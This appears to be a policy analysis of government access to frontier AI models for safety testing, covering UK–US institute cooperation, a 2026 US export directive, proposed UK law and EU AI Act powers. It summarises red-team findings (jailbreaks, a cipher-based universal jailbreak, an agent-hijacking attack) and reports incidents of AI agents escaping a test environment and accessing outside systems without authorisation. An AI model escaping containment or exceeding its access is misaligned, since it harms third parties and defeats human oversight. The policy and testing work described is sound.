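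On 1 April 2024 Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding for their countries' AI safety institutes, now AISI and CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a plan to align the two institutes' testing methods and share information about models' capabilities and risks. The institutes would also explore staff exchanges, and they "intend to perform at least one joint testing exercise" on a model that the public could already use.

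"Intend" is the usual verb in memoranda of understanding, which British governments sign when they want to record a plan without binding themselves in law. Neither side could therefore have accused the other of a breach. The announcement mentions no procedure for requests, no grounds for refusal and no notice period for leaving. The two governments also could not have promised each other access to unreleased models, because those belonged to companies that had not signed.

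Donelan told the *Financial Times* that the partnership was modelled on the one between GCHQ and the National Security Agency, the British and American signals intelligence agencies, according to SiliconANGLE's *US and UK governments agree deal to collaborate on AI safety testing* (2024). The two agencies have shared intercepts under an agreement since 1946. Their partnership has survived many political quarrels, in part because each collects material that the other wants and would lose if the exchange ended.

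The AI institutes had no such leverage over each other. Neither owned a frontier model, and most of the models they both wanted to test were American. Britain contributed expertise and money, committing £100 million to its institute while the United States committed $10 million to its own. Donelan also pointed out that the American government had more influence over the companies and could better hold them to their safety commitments. It did have that influence, but in 2026 it used it to keep models away from British testers.

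In August 2024 the American institute signed its own memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements would give it access to major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute. The American institute planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies. This gave Britain a part in the American arrangement, but only for as long as the Americans wanted its help. Otherwise the British institute depended on what each company chose to offer it.

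### Joint tests before release

In June 2024 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to the American institute under the memorandum. That autumn the two institutes tested an upgraded version together. Each ran its own experiments during a limited period of early access, and they shared their findings with Anthropic before the launch. They published a joint report in November, about four weeks after the upgraded model went on sale.

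The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), which worked in most cases. The institutes noted that researchers had found similar weaknesses in other companies' systems.

In December 2024 the institutes published a second report, on OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. It also solved three cryptography exercises that none of the others did. The difference in overall scores is only four exercises, so it is weak evidence of how much better o1 was at hacking in general. The institutes called their findings preliminary. Neither report said whether the company should release the model, and both were published only after the release.

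The 2025 work went deeper and concentrated on safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of it that September. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without the usual protections, and the written reasoning of an internal safety monitor. AISI's testers looked for ways to get help with biological weapons from GPT-5 and from ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

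CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could combine them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

Anthropic let both institutes attack the filters that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers hid harmful requests in ciphers, among other methods, and found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests. In response, Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards instead of only blocking that jailbreak.

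These accounts come from the companies, which had an incentive to describe the cooperation as a success. The companies also left out the exact attacks, probably for good security reasons, so outsiders can't judge how serious the remaining weaknesses were. Still, the reported fixes are specific, and they are the best evidence that British access benefits the American public, who use the same products.

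AISI's own public findings have often covered many models together. One of its reports, as described by Computer Weekly, found that testers could get around the safeguards of every system they examined, but that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. Models also completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than a tenth about two years earlier.

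By April 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Later that year, testers gave a model internet access and turned off its maker's cyber filters to find the most it could do, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported. Someone who stole the model's weights might get the same results, though an ordinary customer would not.

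While this worked, the British government saw little need for a law. In July 2025 an MP asked whether it would give the institute statutory powers. The government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is a reasonable way to regulate a hospital's diagnostic software, but it does not give anyone access to a model before it is in use.

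### The wider network

The institutes' international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025. The old name included "AI Safety Institutes", a term that no longer suited either the British or the American member.

For their first joint exercise, members tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published. They compared how well it answered academic questions, how often it made up facts when summarising a text, and how it performed in different languages. Later exercises examined languages further and then AI agents. The exercises exposed practical problems, such as small differences in test settings that change a score, and the network's 2026 guidance deals with these. But because the first exercise used public weights, nobody needed the American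 government's permission to take part, so members got no practice in negotiating access to an unreleased model.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 the White House published an executive order that set up a way for the American government to preview new models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, explains that the preview is voluntary and comes before any other "trusted partner" gets access. The threshold for which models it covers is classified, so a foreign institute cannot know in advance whether it will have to wait for a particular model.

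A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for general use. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI attributes the order to a disagreement over a possible jailbreak that adversaries might exploit, and to concern about "emerging and foundational technologies", a phrase from the American export control law of 2018.

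The order applies inside the United States on the same logic as the American rule on deemed exports, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as exporting it. An engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to a British colleague has, in law, exported it to Britain. The colleague could remember the design and take it home, which a rule that applied only at the border would not prevent.

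The ordinary rule has exceptions, notably for permanent residents of the United States. The sentence that RUSI quotes from the directive has none.

Deemed exports also make more sense for designs and source code than for the use of a finished model. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the weights. The Commerce Department has previously advised that a company doesn't export software by letting foreign customers use it on an American server. In June, however, Lutnick banned access itself, at all three of the levels that matter to testers, so a British tester typing questions from London was in the same position as someone asking for a copy of the weights.

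Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all its customers, including Americans. According to RUSI, the company wanted to avoid the difficulties of complying selectively. An online service may know a customer's email address and payment card, but it rarely knows the customer's nationality. A bank in New York might have one account for thousands of employees, many of them foreign. Other firms build the model into their own products and pass its answers on to users whom Anthropic has never dealt with. Anthropic could switch the models off in an afternoon, but to keep serving Americans it would have had to arrange passport checks for all these people, and every mistake might have been a violation.

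The suspension lasted 19 days, until 1 July. The disruption to American customers gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. A narrower order barring only foreign governments' testers would not have disrupted American businesses and might have lasted longer.

The directive came too late to prevent AISI's pre-release evaluations. In a House of Lords debate four days after the directive, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister confirmed that the institute had tested both Mythos and Fable before their launch. A member of the Lords told the minister that AISI had found ways around both models' safeguards, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. The member wanted AISI to have the legal power to delay or prevent such launches in Britain.

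If that account is right, AISI had useful knowledge about the kind of weakness that worried US officials. But its British staff counted as foreign nationals under the order, so they could not have used the model again to check whether a repair worked. The minister could only tell the Lords that the government was in touch with the Americans and monitoring the situation. No agreement obliged the United States to warn Britain or to consider an exception for its testers.

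Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reported that delegates from several other institutes, meeting in Seoul in July, asked for earlier access to the American government's information before it took similar steps. This modest request for notice, rather than a veto, resembles the duty to consult in the US–UK mutual legal assistance treaty, though that duty applies only before one state refuses the other's request. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, also had a larger worry that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave every other country at a strategic disadvantage.

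One response is to build models in Britain. RUSI reports that a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans what it calls Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Such a model might keep some British services running through another American ban. It would do little for AISI's main task, because people in Britain would presumably keep using American models, and testing a British model would not show what the American ones can do.

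### The September request

The next interruption was aimed at AISI itself. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan.

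By then Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice within a month not submitted a model to AISI. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

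The White House made the request because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model very good at finding flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed those flaws. Each extra group with early access adds some risk that the model or its findings will leak.

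That is a good argument against a wide release, but a much weaker one against giving access to a small team of British government testers. They can work on the company's own servers, and their government already shares far more sensitive intelligence with Washington. British hospitals and banks also run much of the same software as American ones, so Britain had the same need to find the flaws early. The same argument could also justify withholding access indefinitely, because the work of securing a country's computer systems never ends.

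A senior American official told Politico that reviewing new models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". This need not conflict with AISI's earlier tests, since American agencies could have gone first and still left AISI some time before launch. A three-week American review would leave AISI three weeks if the developer finished the model six weeks before release, but no time if the developer finished it only three weeks before.

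As far as anyone has reported, the companies were legally free to refuse a request, but Anthropic had good reasons not to. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had sued. RUSI argued in June that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse a supposedly voluntary arrangement. With the June directive, the government had also shown how quickly it could replace a request with an order.

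On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor a Trump representative immediately commented.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap must have been longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had withheld the model before the first report appeared. Even 17 days is more than half the time considered appropriate for most evaluations under the European code of practice.

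The White House made both the request and the reversal informally, and Britain got no published terms to cite if this happened again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted, and suggest that it put more effort into work that depends less on the developers, such as supporting British testing firms and research on how to verify what AI companies do. That work would make the institute less vulnerable, but it would not show Britain what a new model can do before its release.

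They also mention that several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. This gives American officials a practical reason to value the partnership, but it gives Britain little bargaining power because AISI has published the software for anyone to use.

### Parliament and the institute's letter

British ministers had begun to sound more open to legislation before the September request became public. On 23 September Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. He said the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

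In mid-October the government went further and proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article, describes the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. At the end of November, the government was still promising to pass the bill.

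On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The second is the "lack of statutory powers for model access". The committee praised AISI's work but warned that, as long as cooperation is voluntary, companies may decline to share a new model before its release, keep incidents to themselves, or take no action if they and the government assess a model differently.

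The warning about differing assessments concerns more than access. According to the speaker in the Lords, AISI saw Fable 5 before its launch and found problems, but the launch went ahead. A right to test would not have prevented this. The committee therefore treats the lack of power to restrict or halt a model as a separate gap, and the absence of safety evidence before release as another.

The committee also noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and do so outside Britain's jurisdiction. It included a convention on AI safety among five approaches that it thought might all be necessary. Alongside the report, it asked for evidence on how Britain could secure such a convention in 2027, when the country will lead the G20 group of large economies.

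Eleven days later AISI's two directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the directors write that AI companies are already using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. They add that how far it will go is "highly uncertain".

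The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their main conclusion, that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They were unsure of this too, but firmer about existing safety techniques, writing that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

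AISI's arrangements have centred on the period just before a company offers a model to the public. If the most important use of a new model is to help build the next one, that use begins inside the company, perhaps months before any release, and the company might never release the model. An institute whose access rights depended on a release date could keep all those rights and still not see the model. The committee made a related point when it listed weak controls on internal use and training as its fourth gap.

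Burnham responded with diplomacy. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for a "Manchester Compact" that he hopes to agree with the other G20 countries in 2027. One would let independent experts check that developers are managing the risks. He asked the companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. AISI can teach another government how to test a model, but it can't give that government access to one without the developer's agreement.

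### What a British law could change

If Parliament had already passed a law requiring every developer to let AISI test a model before selling it in Britain, Anthropic would have faced a British order in June 2026 to give AISI access to Fable 5 and an American order to refuse it.

If British and American requirements had conflicted, the company would have obeyed the American ones, because its headquarters, most of its staff and its main assets are in the United States, where a person who wilfully breaks export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years. Britain could have punished the company in Britain, but under the *Lotus* rule it could not have sent officials to California to run the tests. The clause the government proposed in October would not have changed that, even though it covers companies anywhere in the world.

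Only the United States can lift an American ban. British orders for emails, for example, became useful only after the CLOUD Act lifted the American bar on disclosure. For models, the United States would have to grant the foreign institute's staff a licence or an exemption.

The threat of a sales ban would also have been empty in June, because the directive had already cut off Anthropic's British customers from Fable 5. The threat works only while the host state allows the company to sell to Britain.

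In September, by contrast, a British law might have helped. The White House's request concerned early access for testers, not later sales to the public. If the companies could not sell an untested model in Britain, each week of delay would have cost them money there. They could also have truthfully told the White House that British law left them no choice. Washington could still have issued a formal order like the one in June, but that takes more effort to justify than a telephone call, and companies can challenge it in court.

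Britain has stronger legal authority over anything on its own territory. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and American companies run some of their models in British data centres. An inspector with a warrant could enter those buildings. But the United States also claims control over some American technology after it leaves the country. Britain objected to this kind of claim when it signed the mutual legal assistance treaty in 1994. A developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments could avoid the problem by keeping each new model off British servers until after its release.

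Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, has drawn a more pessimistic conclusion. He told the BBC in December that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass", according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. That is hard to reconcile with the clause his own government proposed in October. Perhaps ministers distinguish a power they can choose to use from a duty to test every model, since a company is less likely to abandon the British market over a power the government seldom uses.

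He also conflates a legal right to test unreleased models with a legal power to stop sales in Britain, which the committee treated separately. An American ban can make the right to test ineffective, but not the power to stop sales.

A law could still be worth passing because it would let Britain offer access in return. AISI can't promise CAISI access to a model made in London, because it has no right of access itself. It would be in a better position to ask for an American exemption if Parliament gave it that right and a legal duty to protect what it learns.

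## The European Union's orders to foreign companies and its access to Mythos

Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to demand access to AI models that foreign companies offer in its market, a power British ministers are still debating. A separate EU evidence law, which began to apply the same month, lets judges order foreign companies directly to hand over emails and other data. Both laws require these companies to name a representative in the EU, so European officials can serve orders there. The laws differ most when a company's home country forbids it to comply, because only the evidence law sends that conflict to a court.

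### Serving an order in Dublin

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. Potomac Law's *EU e-Evidence Rules Become Operational on August 18, 2026* explains that many non-EU providers must designate an establishment or legal representative in the EU to receive orders.

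Suppose a judge in Lyon wants six months of emails from a Californian provider for an extortion case, and the provider's representative is in Dublin. Having a representative in Ireland will be common. HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* (2026) reports that Ireland expects more than 600 providers could choose to do so. The judge sends the representative a European Production Order. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* explains that the provider then has ten days to hand over the emails, or eight hours in an emergency. If the judge only wants to stop the provider from deleting the emails, she can order it to preserve them for 60 days and extend that by 30.

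Prosecutors can order subscriber information for any crime, but only a judge or court can approve an order for the contents of messages. For orders for message contents, the crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, the same threshold as in the US–UK agreement.

Under Article 8, a judge who orders message contents must normally notify the authorities in the representative's country at the same time. Ireland then has ten days to refuse on limited grounds, for example because the order would violate press freedom. In an emergency, the emails go to Lyon first, and Ireland has 96 hours to object to their use. The judge doesn't have to notify Ireland if she has good reason to think that the crime took place in France and that the person whose emails she wants lives there. Many ordinary cases meet both conditions, so Ireland won't be notified of many of the orders that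 arrive in Dublin. The regulation doesn't require the judge to notify the United States in any of these cases, even if the provider and the emails are both in California.

If the provider ignores the order, the French judge has to ask Ireland to enforce it. Companies that do not comply risk penalties of up to 2% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026). This procedure is consistent with the *Lotus* rule because French officials never exercise power in Ireland, and nobody exercises it in California.

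The system had an uneven start. In March 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported fully implementing the accompanying directive, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). On the day the regulation took effect, the law firm Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still described significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries.

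Safety testers could not use these orders to examine a model. An order must concern a specific crime that has already happened. It also covers only data the provider holds when the order arrives, which excludes the results of tests nobody has run yet.

The regulation may not cover a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other and to services that store or process users' data as an essential part of what they offer. It excludes services whose users communicate only with the provider. A chatbot that keeps a user's files and past conversations might be covered, but its provider could reasonably argue that it is excluded because users talk only to the company's own model.

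### An American ban in a French court

The EU has no executive agreement under the CLOUD Act, so American law still bans the Californian provider from giving message contents to foreign governments. Article 17 of the e-Evidence Regulation provides a procedure for cases where an EU order conflicts with another country's law.

The provider has ten days to send a reasoned objection that identifies the American law and explains why it applies. It can't object merely because it stores the emails in the United States. The judge in Lyon then reconsiders her order. If she still wants the emails, she must ask a designated French court to review the order. The provider keeps the emails in the meantime but does not have to hand them over.

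The court first decides whether the American law applies to these emails and prohibits their disclosure. If not, the order stands. Here it does, so the court has to consider how closely the case is connected to each country, what interest each has in obtaining or protecting the data, and what could happen to the provider if it complied. The regulation gives particular weight to the interests behind the foreign law, including fundamental rights and national security, and to the connection between the crime and each country.

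If the suspect and the victims all live in Lyon, the only American connection is the provider. A French court would probably uphold the order, since the ban would protect no obvious American interest. If the suspect were an American journalist living in Texas, the American interest in protecting speech and privacy would be much stronger, and the court might well lift the order. The judge could then have the emails preserved while requesting them through a mutual legal assistance treaty.

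The court can consult the American authorities about their law. Where the conflict involves national security or defence, the regulation directs the French side to ask them for information. The Americans can therefore explain their objection, but a French court decides how much weight to give it. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, by contrast, the requested state judges its own essential interests.

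Upholding the order does not protect the provider in the United States. A provider with €10 billion in turnover could face a penalty of up to €200 million in Europe if it refused, and possible criminal charges at home if it obeyed. The review is still useful because it stops orders with a weak European claim before the provider has to choose between the two laws. In the remaining cases, only an executive agreement between the EU and the United States would remove the conflict.

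### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before putting its model on the EU market. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 through its AI Office, which also represents the EU in the institutes' network.

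Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) lists three main powers of the office: demanding documentation under Article 91, running evaluations under Article 92 and requesting corrective measures under Article 93. The office can start with documents such as the developer's own test results. It can evaluate the model if the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models.

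Under Article 92, the Commission can demand access to a model for an evaluation through a programming interface or other suitable technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. An interface provides black-box access and perhaps some grey-box access. It is unclear how much further the power goes, because the article does not mention weights, and source code does not contain what a model has learned. Other technical means could plausibly include white-box tests on the developer's own servers, but a developer would have good grounds to resist if the Commission interpreted the phrase as a right to a copy of the model.

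Under Article 93 the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The EU therefore has both powers that the British parliamentary committee listed as missing, over access and over sales. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

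Article 78 requires Commission officials to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, ask only for data they strictly need, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it. A duty to delete suits digital files better than the mutual legal assistance treaty's duty to return them, though a developer would have to trust the officials to comply. The article also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately. Britain's AISI might not qualify, because it is not a regulator.

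It is less clear whether the Commission can demand access before a model's release. Stan reports that it can, but Article 2 of the act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Article 55, however, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A developer could cite Article 2 to refuse access to an unreleased model, and the Commission could cite Article 55 to demand it. Until a court decides, the EU's right to evaluate a model before release is weaker than its right to examine one already on sale.

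### If Washington forbade access

The AI Act has no counterpart to Article 17 of the e-Evidence Regulation. If the Commission demanded access to a model and the American government prohibited it, no court would have to weigh the two governments' interests before the deadline for providing access.

The developer would have some protection, because the Commission must hear a company before fining it and the fine must be proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel or reduce the fine. At each stage the developer could argue that giving access to the model would have been a crime in the United States. But it would already have refused access, and the act would not require the Commission to ask the US government why it objected. The developer would have to choose between breaking American law, risking a European fine and leaving the European market.

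As with a British law, the effect of EU action would depend on how broad the American order was. Threatening to close the European market would be pointless during a ban on all foreign users, like the directive of June 2026. The threat could work against a narrower order that denied only European officials access to a model.

A conflict review would handle such a dispute more carefully. The US government could explain its concerns, and the judges might find that testing the model through an interface met the Commission's needs without exposing what the US wanted to protect. The factors in Article 17 would also suit models fairly well. For example, a model with millions of European users has a strong connection to the EU even if its weights never leave California, while a model that no European can use has little connection.

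The case against a review is that it would be slow and that a host state could trigger one whenever it liked. The American ban on disclosing emails is an old law with a general purpose, but the June directive was an order to one company about two models. If every such order sent the Commission to court, Washington could delay an evaluation past a model's release just by issuing one. Preserving the evidence makes delay tolerable in a criminal case, but it would help much less here because people would be using the model while the court deliberated. A short review with a fixed deadline would avoid most of this problem. The Commission could also commit to weighing the same factors before it fined anyone, which would not require changing the law.

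### The wait for Mythos

The Commission spent the months before its powers took effect asking for access to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic did not release it publicly, but gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their software first.

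On 11 May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to access to Mythos (Schaefer 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). By then, OpenAI had agreed to share its own cyber model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office and with European businesses and governments. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, said that AI companies should not be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety". OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look more helpful than Anthropic.

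Schaefer gives two possible reasons for Anthropic's reluctance. The US government had so far opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might also want only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and contrasted it with AISI, which had a proven record. Both explanations may be right, but the second would be hard for a new institute to overcome, because it needs access to frontier models to build a record of testing them.

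The EU could not yet compel anyone, because its enforcement powers would not take effect for almost three months. Even then, it might have struggled to use them on a model that Anthropic was not offering on the European market. The AI Act may not cover a dangerous model that its developer keeps out of Europe, even though flaws the model finds in common software also endanger European hospitals and banks.

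Commission officials were due to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend the company told the Commission that it would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing, which lets important organisations use Mythos before a wider release. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency with access.

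Before ENISA could start, the two sides still had to agree on how to secure the access at the European end, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. A source at the agency said that nothing was confirmed. Regnier added that the Commission was intensifying its discussions about such models with partners including the United States.

On 12 June the American directive barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5, the version Anthropic had released to selected partners. By 27 June Anthropic had clearance to restore the model to certain American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). The directive ended on 1 July, but ENISA had to wait another ten weeks for access. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that the agency had received Mythos 5 and "is now testing it", according to The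 New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

Anthropic had made its promise about three months before then, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), and ENISA still could not use the newer Mythos 5.1. The directive accounts for only 19 days of the delay. The talks on secure access may explain much of the rest. If so, an agreement that approved an agency's security arrangements in advance would have saved more time than one that only prevented American bans.

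The contrast with OpenAI also suggests that a company's own choices matter a good deal for access, since both companies answered to the US government. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra when it received Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

### ENISA is not evaluating Mythos for the AI Office

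ENISA's job is to help protect European computer systems, and Mythos is mainly a tool for that job. ENISA can use it to look for flaws in software that European governments and companies depend on, and then warn those who can repair the software. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing for this kind of work.

In an evaluation, the AI Office would examine the model itself, including the strength of its safeguards. Its testers might need a version with those safeguards switched off, or access to the model's internal signals. Their findings could lead to an order to change the model or take it off the market. ENISA has no power to order either, and access for cyber defence does not have to include the model's internal signals or a version without safeguards.

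The legal basis also differs. ENISA got access to Mythos because Anthropic offered it, which puts the agency in roughly the same position as AISI. The AI Office can demand access, within the limits of Article 92, and fine a company that refuses. So although the September announcement was welcome for European cyber defence, it gives little indication of how the AI Act would work against a developer that did not want to cooperate.

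There is some overlap, since an agency that uses a model every day will notice what it can do. ENISA could pass useful observations to the AI Office if its terms with Anthropic allowed that. But a company may agree to help a cybersecurity agency find flaws in European software and still object if the agency's notes are used in a case against the company. Terms that don't say whether the notes can be used this way could make the next developer slower to offer access.

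### The first requests for information

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that their title, "Simple request for information", was misleading, and that the office had been very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include testing a model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

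Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October she said that the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reported. The AI Act can reach Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, whereas the US–UK agreements and the Budapest Convention do not.

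Some of the questions were about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to the Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), both companies had already voluntarily disclosed documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

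Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Both happened during the companies' own tests, which might fall under the act's exclusion for testing before release. An agent that breaks into another company's systems can do as much harm during a test as after a launch. If the exclusion applied, the AI Office would have no authority over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

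Asking for documents is the mildest of the office's powers and the least likely to provoke the US government, since an American ban on using a model need not cover a company's written answers about it. These answers can also lead to an evaluation, because the office may test a model when documents are insufficient.

Documents also have limits. Martino Lena points out that developers' safety reports contain judgments that look like technical choices. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task but declined. This was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer might count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an equally capable model. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of where such judgments arise and require developers to explain each decision. This would make the answers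 easier to compare, though the office would still need to run its own tests to find out whether a model that refused could have done the task.

The AI Office has few people to run evaluations. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In a parliamentary reply quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen said that more than 40 of the office's over 140 staff worked in the AI safety unit. On either count, the team is only a little larger than the group of inspectors the PCAOB sent to Hong Kong to examine eight audits at two firms. The AI Office has to cover every major developer, and several of them release new models every few months. It can hire outside experts, but they are scarce too. Virkkunen also said in October that some models had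 become so powerful that they were increasingly difficult to evaluate.

### Hungary's proposal for teams inside laboratories

In October 2026 Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing that the EU go much further, with a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would be involved while companies were still developing and testing their models. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, the experts would assess risks and could intervene if necessary, even by slowing or stopping the development of a model they considered dangerous.

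Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea again at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. He noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called in a recent essay for independent outside experts to take part in development and testing. Tanács argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 give his argument some support, since the company favours outside scrutiny in principle but still withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

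A permanent team would solve problems that a right to evaluate finished models does not. It would see how a company used a model internally before releasing it. It would not have to negotiate access before each evaluation, and its members would have time to design tests for each model.

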